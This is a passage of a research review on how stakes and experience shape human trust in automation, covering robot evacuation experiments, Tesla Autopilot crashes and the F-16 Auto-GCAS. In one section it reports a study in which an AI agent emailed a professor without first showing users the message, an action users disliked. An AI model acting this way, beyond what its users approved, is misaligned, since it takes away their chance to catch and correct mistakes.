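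Suppose that ten red enemies cross the partner's area and the partner, left alone, would stop eight. The participant then earns 8 × 50 − 2 × 30 = 340 points for doing nothing. If she takes over and destroys all ten, she earns 300. She has kept the no-fly zone clear and has a lower score to show for it. If the partner stops a share p of the enemies, and she never misses, stepping in pays only when

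30 > 50p − 30(1 − p),

which means that p is below 0.75. The threshold is the same for the orange enemies, which were worth half as much. More enemies got through the partner's area than through the participants' own, so people had some reason to step in. Whether they did so too often depends on how reliable the partner was, and on whether a missed target matters more than a lost point. In real air defence it surely would.

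This calculation does not include the size of the stake. A participant who wants to reach the required score should play the same way for $10 as for $40, except that she may try harder for $40. The extra interventions could therefore reflect lower trust or more effort. Shaw gives no test statistics or trust ratings for this experiment, so it is hard to tell how large the effect was or whether the participants' opinion of the partner changed.

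The same experiment probably appears in two other places. Shaw's list of publications from the project includes a 2017 conference paper by Satterfield, Baldwin, de Visser and Shaw, *The Influence of Risky Conditions on Trust in Autonomous Systems*. Satterfield's 2016 doctoral thesis, *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, begins with a study of whether trust in an autonomous teammate differs between low and high risk. Shaw supervised the thesis, and Baldwin and de Visser sat on its committee. Because the same researchers were asking the same question in the same years, it is safest to count the three reports as one experiment on 30 people rather than as three results that agree.

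Satterfield is also more cautious than Shaw. The thesis's two studies gave mixed evidence that trust falls as risk rises, and clearer evidence that people trust automation less after seeing it fail in training.

### What people could do instead

Perkins and colleagues (2010) also found that people relied less on automation under risk. Their participants planned routes with an automated aid while a cover story varied the hazards on the road. Lyons and Stokes, in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, used a cover story about attacks on a military convoy, but their participants relied more on an automated tool when the risk was high. Sato and colleagues (2020) told one group that they would have to repeat the experiment if they did badly. The threat had no main effect on performance, how people divided their attention or how much they trusted the aid.

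These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experimenters gave people different alternatives to the machine. In the convoy experiment, the alternative was a human adviser who gave no reasons and, when the risk was high, always contradicted the tool's information about earlier attacks. The result is at least as much about a bad adviser as about a general tendency to lean towards automation under risk, though some researchers have taken it as a sign of that tendency.

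Sato's participants had an aid that only supplied information, so they had less opportunity to hand work over to it. Users of the information aid on the virtual ramp hardly changed their behaviour either. Participants did notice the threat, since those who received it felt considerably more at risk. Under a heavy workload, they also reported slightly more trust in the aid than the other group did, perhaps because a machine looks better to someone who is struggling to cope alone.

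In *Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents*, Liehner, Brauner and colleagues (2021) had 43 people decide 108 times whether an automated vehicle or a person should deliver a package in a warehouse, a town or a hospital. Manual delivery never failed, while the vehicle was 60, 80 or 100% reliable. The two options' expected profits were within 10% of each other, and each had the higher expected profit equally often, so profit alone gave no consistent reason to prefer either.

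Participants chose the machine in 64% of trials when only the machine could be damaged, in 73% when other property was at risk, and in 36% when bystanders could be injured. The rise from 64% to 73% is odd if higher stakes simply make people more cautious. The fall to 36% is large, and may understate how careful people were. The machine was perfectly reliable in a third of the trials, so someone who never put a bystander at risk could still have chosen it 33% of the time. But the bystanders were pictures on a screen, and participants who refused the machine lost only imaginary profit.

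| Experiment | What participants could lose | Alternative to relying on the machine | Effect of higher stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins and colleagues | Nothing; the hazards were a story | Presumably their own choice of route | Less reliance |
| Lyons and Stokes | Nothing; the attacks were a story | A human adviser who gave no reasons | More reliance on the tool |
| Sato and colleagues | Time | Little; the aid only supplied information | No main effect |
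| Virtual ramp, decision aid | A simulated fall | Taking the readings themselves | More checking |
| Shaw | $10 or $40 | Destroying the enemies themselves | More takeovers |
| Liehner and colleagues | Nothing; the injuries were imaginary | A manual delivery that never failed | Less reliance when people could be hurt |

A small extension of the checking model shows why the alternative matters. Say a person believes that the machine fails with probability m and the alternative with probability a, and that the alternative takes c more units of effort. A failure costs L units. She should choose the alternative when

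(m − a) × L > c.

Higher stakes push people towards whichever option they believe is less likely to fail, and that can be the machine. If a user thinks the machine fails 2% of the time and she would fail 1% of the time, and doing the job herself takes effort equivalent to one unit of loss, she should take over once the loss from a failure exceeds 100 units. If she thinks the rates are reversed, no loss is large enough to make her take over, because doing so would add both effort and risk.

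This explanation came after the results, and with so few experiments it is easy to find one that fits. A proper test would keep the machine and the stakes the same and vary how good the alternative is.

### Different kinds of vulnerability

In *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues pooled the results of 21 studies published between 2011 and 2020. They grouped the studies by what made participants vulnerable: depending on a robot of uncertain competence, giving it personal information, playing a game for money, or being close to a large, heavy machine.

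After four outliers were removed, the meta-analysis found an average effect on trust of 0.33 standard deviations. That figure measures the effect of whatever each experimenter changed about the robot, such as its voice, where it looked or its reputation. The meta-analysis used vulnerability only to group the studies, and none of the groups compared high stakes with low ones as such. It therefore can't show whether people trust a robot more or less when they have more to lose.

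The groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.53). The average effect was largest where people depended on the robot's competence, at 0.49, and smallest for large robots, at 0.13. McKenna and colleagues suggest that the risk of physical harm makes trust difficult to build, but they have too little data to support this. The figure for large robots rests on three studies and has a standard error of 0.29, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. In one of the three, the robot picked out items for recycling, which few people would find frightening. Two of the four outliers came from a study of a large robot, and both were negative, so removing them raised the figure.

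The most useful result may be that, in nearly ten years of research, McKenna and colleagues found only a few usable studies in which the robot was big enough to hurt someone.

### Ten cents a question

People with good reason to be careful may still not know that the machine is unreliable. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer, and some also had advice from a language model. The researchers deliberately chose questions that this model almost always got wrong, although stronger models often got them right.

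In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining to answer cost nothing. They could lose up to 60 cents, more than their base pay of 30 pence. One of these experiments had 843 participants and reminded those with money at stake of the payment rule at every question. Participants with money at stake asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those with nothing at stake. Their share of correct answers was higher, at 16% compared with 11%, and they declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. In another experiment, which displayed the advice automatically, money again raised the share of correct answers, from 7 to 14%.

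People relied on the advice less when errors cost them money, but they still relied on it far too much. With money at stake and the AI available, they answered 16% of the questions correctly, declined 8% and got 76% wrong. At those rates, a participant would lose about 36 cents over six questions. With the same stakes and no AI, people answered 27% correctly and declined 41%, so a participant would lose about 3 cents.

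One experiment asked people how sure they were of their answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those with AI advice averaged 76 when nothing was at stake and 74 when money was, a difference that was not statistically significant. Under the payment rule, an answer was worth giving if it was more likely to be right than wrong, so someone who was 74% sure had good reason to give it. The incentive could therefore work as intended and still leave people losing money, because they overestimated their chances of being right.

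The stakes gave participants a reason to doubt the advice or look elsewhere, but no information about how bad the advice was. An operator who cannot independently check a machine is in a similar position, however much she stands to lose. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants consulted other sources.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Errors are more serious when nobody can correct them. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students five everyday tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files, write them and send emails. For each task, the students rated from one to five how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. Trust averaged 3.10 when the agent emailed a professor without showing them the message first, and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other four tasks. Their desire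 for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 for the email and at most 2.85 for the other tasks.

The researchers had classed the email task as moderate-stakes. In the highest-stakes task, the agent worked out which version of an assignment a student should hand in for a grade. Trust there was 3.80, and the desire to approve the agent's work first was the lowest of any task, at 2.40. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust more when an action is irreversible and visible to others than when the stakes are high.

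This is plausible, but the two tasks differ in too many ways to establish it. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of irreversibility. They also classify the assignment task as irreversible, although the agent only identified a file and the student could check it before handing anything in. The students rated the agent's success on the email task at 3.70, against 4.30 or more for the other tasks, which could lower trust by itself. The agent also used a test email account and invented documents, so no student risked their standing with a real professor.

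Poor performance does less to explain the demand for approval, because many students who wanted a preview thought the email was adequate or good. One had told the agent to send the message once it was written and still thought it should have waited for a person to review it. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for dissatisfaction with an agent that acted without permission, even if it acted competently. The demand also makes sense because a student can take as long as she likes to check a recommendation, but she can only catch and correct mistakes in an email before it is sent. An agent that sends it at once takes away that chance, and she can object to this without thinking that the agent makes many mistakes.

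## How do people behave when they believe the danger is real?

Participants on a virtual ramp know that they cannot really fall. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) tried to remove that kind of reassurance by setting off a fire alarm without telling people that it was part of an experiment. Drivers of partly automated cars provide another kind of evidence because the danger they face is real.

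### A fire alarm and a guide robot

The best-known experiment is in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, without telling them what the study was about. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which only appeared to be autonomous.

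The main experiment had 26 participants. The robot went straight to the conference room for half of them, but for the rest it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The participants then closed the conference room door, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm.

When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs. It pointed with its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs.

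The researchers expected people to ignore a robot that had already lost its way, but all 26 people they counted followed it. According to Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016), 30 people started, but the researchers removed two from the study and another two never left the conference room. If we include the two who stayed, 26 of 28 followed the robot.

The other volunteers took part in three small follow-ups. In one, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said that it had broken down. In another, it was immobilised. In the third, it pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way and no visible exit. Robinette told R&D World (*Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, 2016) that, of the 42 volunteers in total, 37 followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Since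 26 of the 37 were in the main experiment, 11 of the 16 people in the follow-ups must have followed the instructions.

Only six people faced the dark room, the most severe test, according to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the researchers. Most of the six did not leave the way they had come in, and some went where the robot pointed. People began to question the robot when it made obvious errors during the emergency, which they had not done after its earlier errors.

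### The same mistake on a screen

The result surprised the researchers because their own virtual experiments had suggested the opposite. The closest comparison is *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015). Online participants followed a simulated robot through an office to a meeting room, then read that a fire alarm had sounded and that they would not survive unless they got out quickly. They had 30 seconds. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, although a marked one was about as close. In the emergency, 71% of the people whose robot had taken a direct route to the meeting room followed it, compared with 24% of those whose robot had taken a roundabout route.

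Chance cannot explain why 24% of people followed a robot on a screen but all 13 followed one in a real corridor. If each person had a 24% chance of following, all 13 would do so about once in 100 million experiments. But the two experiments differed in much more than the smoke. The corridor experiment used students who had walked behind a physical robot, and the screen experiment used people at home who were paid $2 to move through an on-screen office.

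In another pair of virtual experiments, imagined danger made people more sensitive to a robot's mistakes. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) let people choose whether to use a guide robot in a maze, then choose again for a second maze. In one experiment, 106 people were offered a $1 bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds. In the other, 129 people were told to act as they would in a real emergency, and that they would survive only if they got out within 60 seconds.

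| | Bonus version | Survival version |
|---|---|---|
| Used the robot in the first maze | 85% | 70% |
| Used it again after it had guided them well | 83% | 97% |
| Used it again after it had failed | 70% | About 50% |

The last two rows cover only people who had used the robot the first time. Stated trust fell by about the same amount after a failure in both versions, but use of the robot fell only in the survival version. Many people who refused the robot at the start of that version wrote that they were unwilling to let a machine decide whether they lived. This fits the idea that trust and reliance are linked when the stakes are high. But the stakes may not explain the whole difference, because the survival version also used a different robot, with arms and an emergency sign, and the researchers ran the two versions as separate experiments.

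A robot's record can also matter less than what it does at the moment of choice. In the 2015 study, as the emergency began, some of the robots that had taken the roundabout route displayed a promise to be a better guide "this time". People then followed them about as often as they followed a robot that had made no mistake. A similar promise straight after the mistake had no clear effect. Another message, "This exit is closer", also got people to follow the robot again, even though the exit was not closer and nobody tried to check. The real robot in the smoky corridor made no promises, but it lit up and began to point just when people had to decide, which may have had a similar effect.

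The effect of an earlier mistake varies even among virtual studies. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports one in which 75% of people followed a robot that offered to lead them all the way to an exit. An earlier mistake reduced this to 60%, a much smaller drop than in the 2015 study. Seeing a crowd run the other way reduced it to 45%, and the two together reduced it to under 12%. Half of the volunteers in the main Georgia Tech experiment had seen the robot make a mistake, but none had a crowd to follow. The result might have been very different if other people had been running for the marked exit.

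### Why did they follow?

The main Georgia Tech experiment compared people who had seen the robot make mistakes with people who had not, and found that the mistakes made little difference in this setting. Because everyone faced the same smoke, alarm and building, the experiment cannot show why people followed the robot.

The volunteers may have been deferring to the experimenters. They had begun the session by following the robot as instructed, and many of the people who obeyed Salem's faulty robot said that they were just following instructions. Simple deference fits less well with the follow-up in which an experimenter announced that the robot had broken down, although a volunteer could have assumed that somebody had since repaired it. Afterwards, most participants said that the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would have programmed it to lead people astray. Those who gave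 the second reason were trusting the people behind the robot.

A field study by Booth and colleagues (2017), summarised in Wagner's slides, avoids this problem because its participants did not know they were in an experiment. A robot waited at the locked door of a university dormitory and asked students to let it in. About 80% of individuals did so when it was carrying food. In interviews afterwards, 15 people said they had considered that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in. They had no experimenter to obey and no alarm to hurry them, and they could easily have left the door shut. However, considering that something might be a bomb is much weaker than believing it is one, and most of them may have dismissed the thought at once.

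The evacuees may also have seen no good alternative to following the robot. Few noticed the exit sign, and the hallway they had come in by was full of smoke. When the stakes are higher, people have more reason to choose the option that seems less likely to fail, and a volunteer could sensibly have thought that was the robot. Still, evacuees tend to leave by the door they came in through, so the robot probably did change where people went. The main experiment had no group without a robot, so it could not measure how much.

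Time pressure alone is an unlikely explanation, because people in the virtual office had only 30 seconds and most abandoned the faulty robot. But a real alarm might affect people in ways that a countdown on a screen does not. Wagner argues that emergencies trigger fight-or-flight responses, which change how people make decisions, but only if people believe they may be in danger.

The volunteers may not have believed the danger was real. Wagner's slides report that they gave the emergency low scores for realism, although their confusion changed noticeably. They may have scored it low because they had learned by then that there was no fire. But if many of them already suspected in the corridor that the smoke was fake, they had little reason to look for the safest exit and some reason to see where the robot went. In that case, the experiment would be weaker evidence about behaviour in real danger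 than its reputation suggests.

The researchers favour overtrust as the explanation. Wagner told Georgia Tech that people seem to believe such robots "would never make mistakes or have any kind of fault". Some of the volunteers probably did overtrust the robot, but the headline figure overstates the evidence. Thirteen of the 26 had not seen it make a mistake. The others had seen it get lost on the way to a meeting room. That was a reason to doubt the robot, but it did not prove that the robot would fail to direct them to an exit, and in the main experiment it did point to a real one. Overtrust is easiest to establish in the dark-room condition, where the robot's advice was plainly bad, but that condition had only six participants.

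*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling in danger may itself increase overtrust, because frightened people are glad to hand over responsibility. This would explain the difference between the corridor and the virtual office. But the suggestion rests on comparing experiments that differed in many ways, and imagined danger had the opposite effect in the maze experiments.

A better test would rule out some of these explanations in advance. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes one in virtual reality. Participants first explore a building freely, and the robot tells them they can use any exit they see. In a second building, the robot makes two navigation errors, and then a gunman attacks. For some participants, the robot announces that it is powering down, so the team can see what people do without its advice. It tells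 the others to hide, and later tries to lead them towards the gunman and away from exits they have seen other people escape through. The team is also adding suits that give small electric shocks, so that bad choices can cause pain. The team reports that participants take the crisis seriously and behave much as people did in the physical experiments, but gives no figures for how many follow the robot.

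### Drivers who stop watching

Drivers of partly automated cars use the same system for months, whereas the evacuees met their robot once, for a few minutes. The drivers also have every reason to know that crashes kill people. These cars steer and control their speed on some roads, but the driver must keep watching and be ready to take over at any moment. Some drivers have nevertheless filmed themselves sitting in the back seat at motorway speed.

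Ordinary drivers pay less attention as they get used to driving automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded 20 volunteers for a month as they drove cars with driver assistance on their usual journeys. Ten of them had a car that could keep itself in the middle of its lane. After a month, these drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The sample is small, but the drivers knew that cameras were recording them, which if anything should have made them more careful.

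In 2018, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, steered into a barrier on a motorway in Mountain View, California, and the driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that he had not reacted because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and because he relied too much on Autopilot. His family said he had complained that the car had previously steered towards the same barrier. He seems to have known about the fault that killed him, so it is hard to attribute his death simply to ignorance of what the system could do.

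The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) carried out the largest official investigation of this problem, which looked at Teslas using Autopilot. It closed the investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit a vehicle or other obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to respond. These 211 crashes killed 14 people. In 59 of the crashes that the agency examined, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the collision, and in 19 of those it was visible for at least ten.

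Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger driver warnings, and in April 2024 NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the recall was enough. In October 2025 the agency began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas over reports that the company's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, had broken traffic laws, for instance by running red lights. Such errors may leave even an attentive driver little time to react, so inattention will not explain every crash.

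These records include only cases in which both the car and the driver failed. Nobody files a report when a driver sees the hazard and brakes, so we cannot determine from the records what share of drivers are inattentive, or whether the cars are more dangerous than ordinary ones. The records do show that these drivers were not watching the road even though their lives were at risk.

### What a year without a crash teaches

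Successful trips give a driver a good reason to think better of the car. Suppose she starts out cautious, as if she had seen it make one dangerous error in 20 trips. If she treats each uneventful trip as one more piece of evidence, then after n of them her estimate of the chance of an error on the next trip is

1 / (20 + n).

After 480 trips, about a year of commuting, the estimate has fallen from 1 in 20 to 1 in 500. If the true rate is 1 in 5,000, she had a 91% chance of getting through the year without seeing an error, so most drivers in her position would have the same reassuring experience.

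A crash is still as serious as it was on the first day. If it takes away 5,000 days of healthy life, as in the earlier braking example, and happens whenever the car makes an error that she fails to notice, then by her own estimate she risks 5,000/500 = 10 days of life each time she stops watching for a whole trip. If the effort of watching is as unpleasant as losing a hundredth of a day, about a quarter of an hour, it would make sense to stop only when her estimate had fallen to 1 in 500,000. At 480 trips a year, that would take over a thousand years.

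So experience can justify a large drop in perceived risk but still fall far short of justifying inattention. Drivers who look away after a month cannot be reasoning this way. They may treat rare errors as impossible, or consider how often errors happen but not how serious they could be. Or they may not be choosing to look away at all, since people find it hard to keep watching for something that almost never happens. Participants' fear on the virtual ramp faded within a single session, and commuters have far more time to get used to the motorway.

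Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues (2021), in *Overtrusting robots*, distinguish overtrust from complacency, which means no longer monitoring a system as closely as it needs. A driver could accurately describe her car's weaknesses in a questionnaire and still be looking at her phone when one of them mattered. The Mountain View driver may have been in this position.

Inattentive drivers also miss evidence that might persuade them to pay attention. A driver who is reading a message doesn't notice when the car drifts towards the next lane or brakes late, so she remembers the trip as another success. If she had been watching, she would have learned from these small errors where the car performs poorly.

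Laboratory studies of driving can easily miss this process because they have to show people errors within an hour or so. Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025), in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, had 70 people watch recordings of real automated drives on a desktop screen. Beforehand, one group learned about the dangers of such vehicles, including a figure of 9.1 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.1 for cars with human drivers. A second group learned about their safety benefits, and a third heard nothing about risk. Everyone watched one drive with errors, such as a failure to get through a construction zone, and one without.

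The car's errors affected trust, but what people had heard about the risk had no significant effect. Li and colleagues did find that an introduction could change trust, so the null result may not hold for every kind of information. If people do judge a car mainly by what they see it do, the consequences on the road are worrying. These participants saw errors in half of their drives, but a commuter may see none in a year, and her trust will rise despite any warnings in the manual.

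### When danger makes people careful

People seem to become careful when they connect the danger with relying on the machine; danger alone does not reliably have this effect. In the survival maze, some participants made that connection and refused to trust a robot with their lives. In the smoky corridor, the threat appeared to come from the fire, and the robot looked like a way to escape it, so situational risk was high but relational risk seemed low. Fear of the fire could then make people more willing to follow the robot, even if it had just got lost.

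A driver's situation is different because the danger does come from relying on the car, but an ordinary trip gives her no reason to be afraid. Telling her that crashes are deadly is unlikely to help much, since she already knows that. She would need to learn when this car is likely to fail, and to be reminded shortly before it does. The evacuation experiments partly support this, because a robot's mistakes and promises influenced people most when they came as people were deciding what to do.

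## How do pilots come to trust a system that takes the controls?

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control and pulls the aircraft up when a crash into the ground looks imminent, then returns control to the pilot. Like drivers of partly automated cars, F-16 pilots depend on the system for years and could die if it failed, but most have never seen it act. Researchers interviewed its test pilots before the US Air Force put it into service, and later questioned pilots in ordinary squadrons.

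Auto-GCAS exists to prevent crashes in which nothing is wrong with the aircraft. A pilot may lose track of which way is up, concentrate too hard on a target, or pass out when a tight turn drives blood away from the brain. *Auto GCAS*, a web page by F-16 maker Lockheed Martin, cites Air Force statistics in which such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

### The last second and a half

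Niedober, Ho and colleagues describe the system in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*. Navigation equipment locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain. Software projects the flight path over the map, works out the shape of the ground nearby and compares the two. If the path leads into the ground, the software waits until almost the last moment, then levels the wings and pulls up at 5 g, which makes the pilot feel five times as heavy as usual.

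Earlier systems only warned the pilot. They gave so many needless warnings that pilots turned them off, and a pilot who has passed out cannot respond to a warning. A Defense Department review in 2005–06 found that the rate of these crashes had not changed despite many warning systems.

A needless automatic pull-up is a much greater nuisance than a needless warning, and fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. In 1997, testers therefore used flight tests to find the point at which pilots would no longer mind the system taking over. Pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The testers concluded that pilots would accept an automatic pull-up that began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still clear the ground.

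Those 1.5 seconds are the engineers' only margin for errors in the map, the navigation and the prediction of how the aircraft will respond.

Earlier designers had measured nuisance by height above the ground. A rough calculation shows why time works better. An aircraft that pulls up at 5 g accelerates upwards at about 4 g, because 1 g only offsets gravity. At speed v it follows an arc of radius r = v²/4g, and coming out of a dive at angle θ uses up a height of

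r × (1 − cos θ).

At 250 metres per second, r is about 1,590 metres. The margin of 1.5 seconds adds another 1.5 × v × sin θ.

| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost in the 1.5 seconds before | Height at which the system acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 24 m | 65 m | 89 m |
| 30° | 213 m | 188 m | 401 m |
| 60° | 796 m | 325 m | 1,121 m |

A real pull-up would start somewhat higher, because the aircraft needs time to roll upright and reach 5 g. A system that always acted at 400 metres would interrupt a pilot in a 10° dive far too early, while one that always acted at 89 metres would be too late in a 30° dive.

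Takeover heights in real incidents are in the same range. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* describes two incidents in 2020 in which the software took over at about 2,600 feet (800 metres) and about 4,000 feet (1,200 metres) above the ground. The aircraft's speed and flight path determined these heights, according to the Air Force Safety Center. Both pilots came round during the pull-up and helped to complete it, but without the software they would have been too late to save themselves.

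### Leaving it on or switching it off

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that the designers of Auto-GCAS ranked their aims. The system must first do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, then not interfere with the mission, and only then avoid collisions. A pull-up at the wrong moment can itself cause a disaster, which is a reason to rank collision avoidance last. It could put the aircraft in the path of another in the same formation, injure a pilot who is not braced for it, or lift a low-flying aircraft into view of enemy radar.

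Pilots can turn the system off during operations, and a pilot who expects many needless pull-ups might have good reason to. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system prevents one fatal crash every 100,000 flying hours and that one in 500 needless pull-ups is fatal. The pilot would be safer with the system off if needless pull-ups happened more than once every 200 hours. If enemy radar raised the fatal share to one in 50, the threshold would be once every 2,000 hours.

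The danger of flying without the system is easier to document. The US Navy said in a budget request, quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), that Auto-GCAS could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 crashes over the past two decades. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in September 2026 that the Navy would begin installing it.

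A pilot also has to decide in advance whether to rely on the system, because she cannot decide after she has passed out or while she wrongly believes that she is flying level. She relies on it by leaving it on during all the flights when she does not expect to need it.

### What the test pilots said

Nhut Ho, an engineer at California State University, Northridge, led a study of Auto-GCAS from 2012 to 2014 (Lachance, 2015, *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*). The researchers gave 15 test pilots a questionnaire, then interviewed them. They also watched test missions and spent time with pilots at conferences and meals. Lyons and colleagues report some of the results, and *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, gives a fuller account. Both teams describe 15 test pilots, apparently the same ones,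 so their agreement is not a replication.

Pilots' trust grew most because the system rarely acted when it was not needed. They said it pulled up no sooner than they would have themselves. They also knew the manoeuvre, because they had been trained to roll level and pull in the same way. Seeing the system work in tests helped too, as did a pair of arrowheads on the display in front of the pilot, which move towards each other as a pull-up approaches.

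Before they had flown with the system, pilots trusted it more because they thought well of the engineers who had built it. They also said they were more likely to trust a new technology if another pilot presented it than if an engineer or manager did. Relying on people in this way may be reasonable when pilots cannot inspect the software themselves, and it fits the view that trust in a machine is partly trust in the people behind it.

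Rumours lowered trust in Auto-GCAS. According to one, a crash had shown that the system did not work, but the crashed aircraft did not have it installed. Other pilots thought they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had used a different system with a similar name. Some decision-makers also believed that good pilots don't crash and so don't need such a system. A number of the test pilots said that Auto-GCAS would benefit their colleagues but that they would not need it themselves. If everyone in a squadron thought this way, they could all approve of the system and still leave it off.

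Koltai and colleagues asked the pilots to plot their initial and current trust in the system against how capable they thought it was. A diagonal line showed where trust would match capability. The 11 pilots who completed the graph mostly placed their early trust well below the line and their later trust just under it. The researchers describe this as trust becoming calibrated, with some healthy scepticism remaining.

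But the graph compares pilots' trust with how capable they thought the system was. A pilot who badly overestimated the system and trusted it accordingly would still fall on the graph's line. The pilots also drew both points from memory, after the system had done well in its tests. The graph is good evidence that they came to feel comfortable with Auto-GCAS, but much weaker evidence that their trust matched its real performance.

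The pilots accepted more automation than their reputation for independence might suggest. On a ten-step scale, 65% of them chose level seven, where the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did, as the highest level they would be comfortable with for Auto-GCAS. Niedober and colleagues put the same question to 15 engineers who had worked on the system, and 80% chose level seven for themselves. Level seven was also the engineers' most common guess about what pilots would choose, picked by 46%.

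Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that their pilots may have been unusually positive about the system because they had helped develop and test it. The tests also differed from the emergencies that Auto-GCAS is designed for. A test pilot who dives at a mountain on purpose knows where the ground is and expects the pull-up. She can confirm that the manoeuvre works, but she doesn't learn how it feels when the system takes the controls while she thinks nothing is wrong.

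### Flying lower because of it

A safety system can lead people to take more risks. Three of the 15 test pilots said that having Auto-GCAS would change the way they flew, and one reported being more comfortable flying lower. The researchers worried that pilots would use the system as a combat tool, flying more aggressively because they expected it to save them.

The arrowheads caused the most argument. They let a pilot see an automatic pull-up coming and carry out her own manoeuvre first. Transparency had helped the test pilots trust the system, but a pilot could misuse the arrowheads to gauge how close to the ground she can go. Pilots who tested the system during its development typically wanted the arrowheads off by default, while those who tested it for operational use typically wanted them on.

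If pilots take moderately more risks because they trust Auto-GCAS, that should not cancel out the system's benefit, as long as the resulting emergencies resemble past ones. Engineers built the system to prevent up to 98% of the crashes in the historical record. If it prevented the full 98%, two crashes would remain for every 100 that would have happened without it. If pilots got into twice as many emergencies, four crashes would remain, and they would have to get into 50 times as many before the benefit disappeared. But the new emergencies may differ from past ones, because pilots who fly lower also face dangers that a terrain map leaves out, such as birds.

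The 98% describes past crashes by pilots who did not have the system and did not fly with it in mind, so it does not measure the chance that Auto-GCAS will save a pilot who deliberately tests its limits. NAVAIR (2025), the US Navy's aviation systems command, quotes a similar warning from an officer who tested the Navy's related system for older Hornets. He said it made protection far more robust but did not replace disciplined planning and flying.

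### Pilots who had not helped to build it

The Air Force began to introduce Auto-GCAS in September 2014. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a slide deck published by a society of air safety investigators, reports that the system had met "fierce resistance from the pilot community". According to the slides, several things helped build trust, including extensive interviews and surveys of pilots, repeated revisions to the design, and a system whose workings pilots could see.

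Lachance describes a four-year field study that the Air Force planned. Researchers would interview F-16 pilots at bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea to track their trust and concerns over time. In 2017, Ho and colleagues published results from the first year. Pilots generally accepted and trusted the system, and reports that it had saved lives raised their trust. They did not think an activation damaged a pilot's reputation, which matters because a pilot who feared embarrassment would have a reason to switch the system off. As in the earlier study, the display cue seemed able to change how people flew.

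Pilots in these interviews also tended to blame faults on hardware. They may have been right, but blaming the hardware protects a pilot's opinion of the software without making her any safer. If a sensor fails and the aircraft does not pull up, she is in as much danger as if the algorithm had failed.

In *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) surveyed 142 operational Air Force fighter pilots online about their attitudes to the system and a number of psychological factors. They found that trust was associated with the pilots' characteristics, what they had learned about the system, and the situation. It is reassuring that people whose lives depend on the system show a pattern broadly similar to that found in laboratory research on trust in automation, but a one-time survey can't show which of these factors produced the trust.

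Seventeen of the pilots, about 12%, said they had experienced an activation. The other 125 were rating a system that had never taken the controls from them. They are in a similar position to the driver in the earlier example, who goes a year without seeing her car make an error. But she sees the car steer every day, whereas a pilot learns almost nothing from an uneventful flight about whether Auto-GCAS would work, only that it did not pull up when it shouldn't have.

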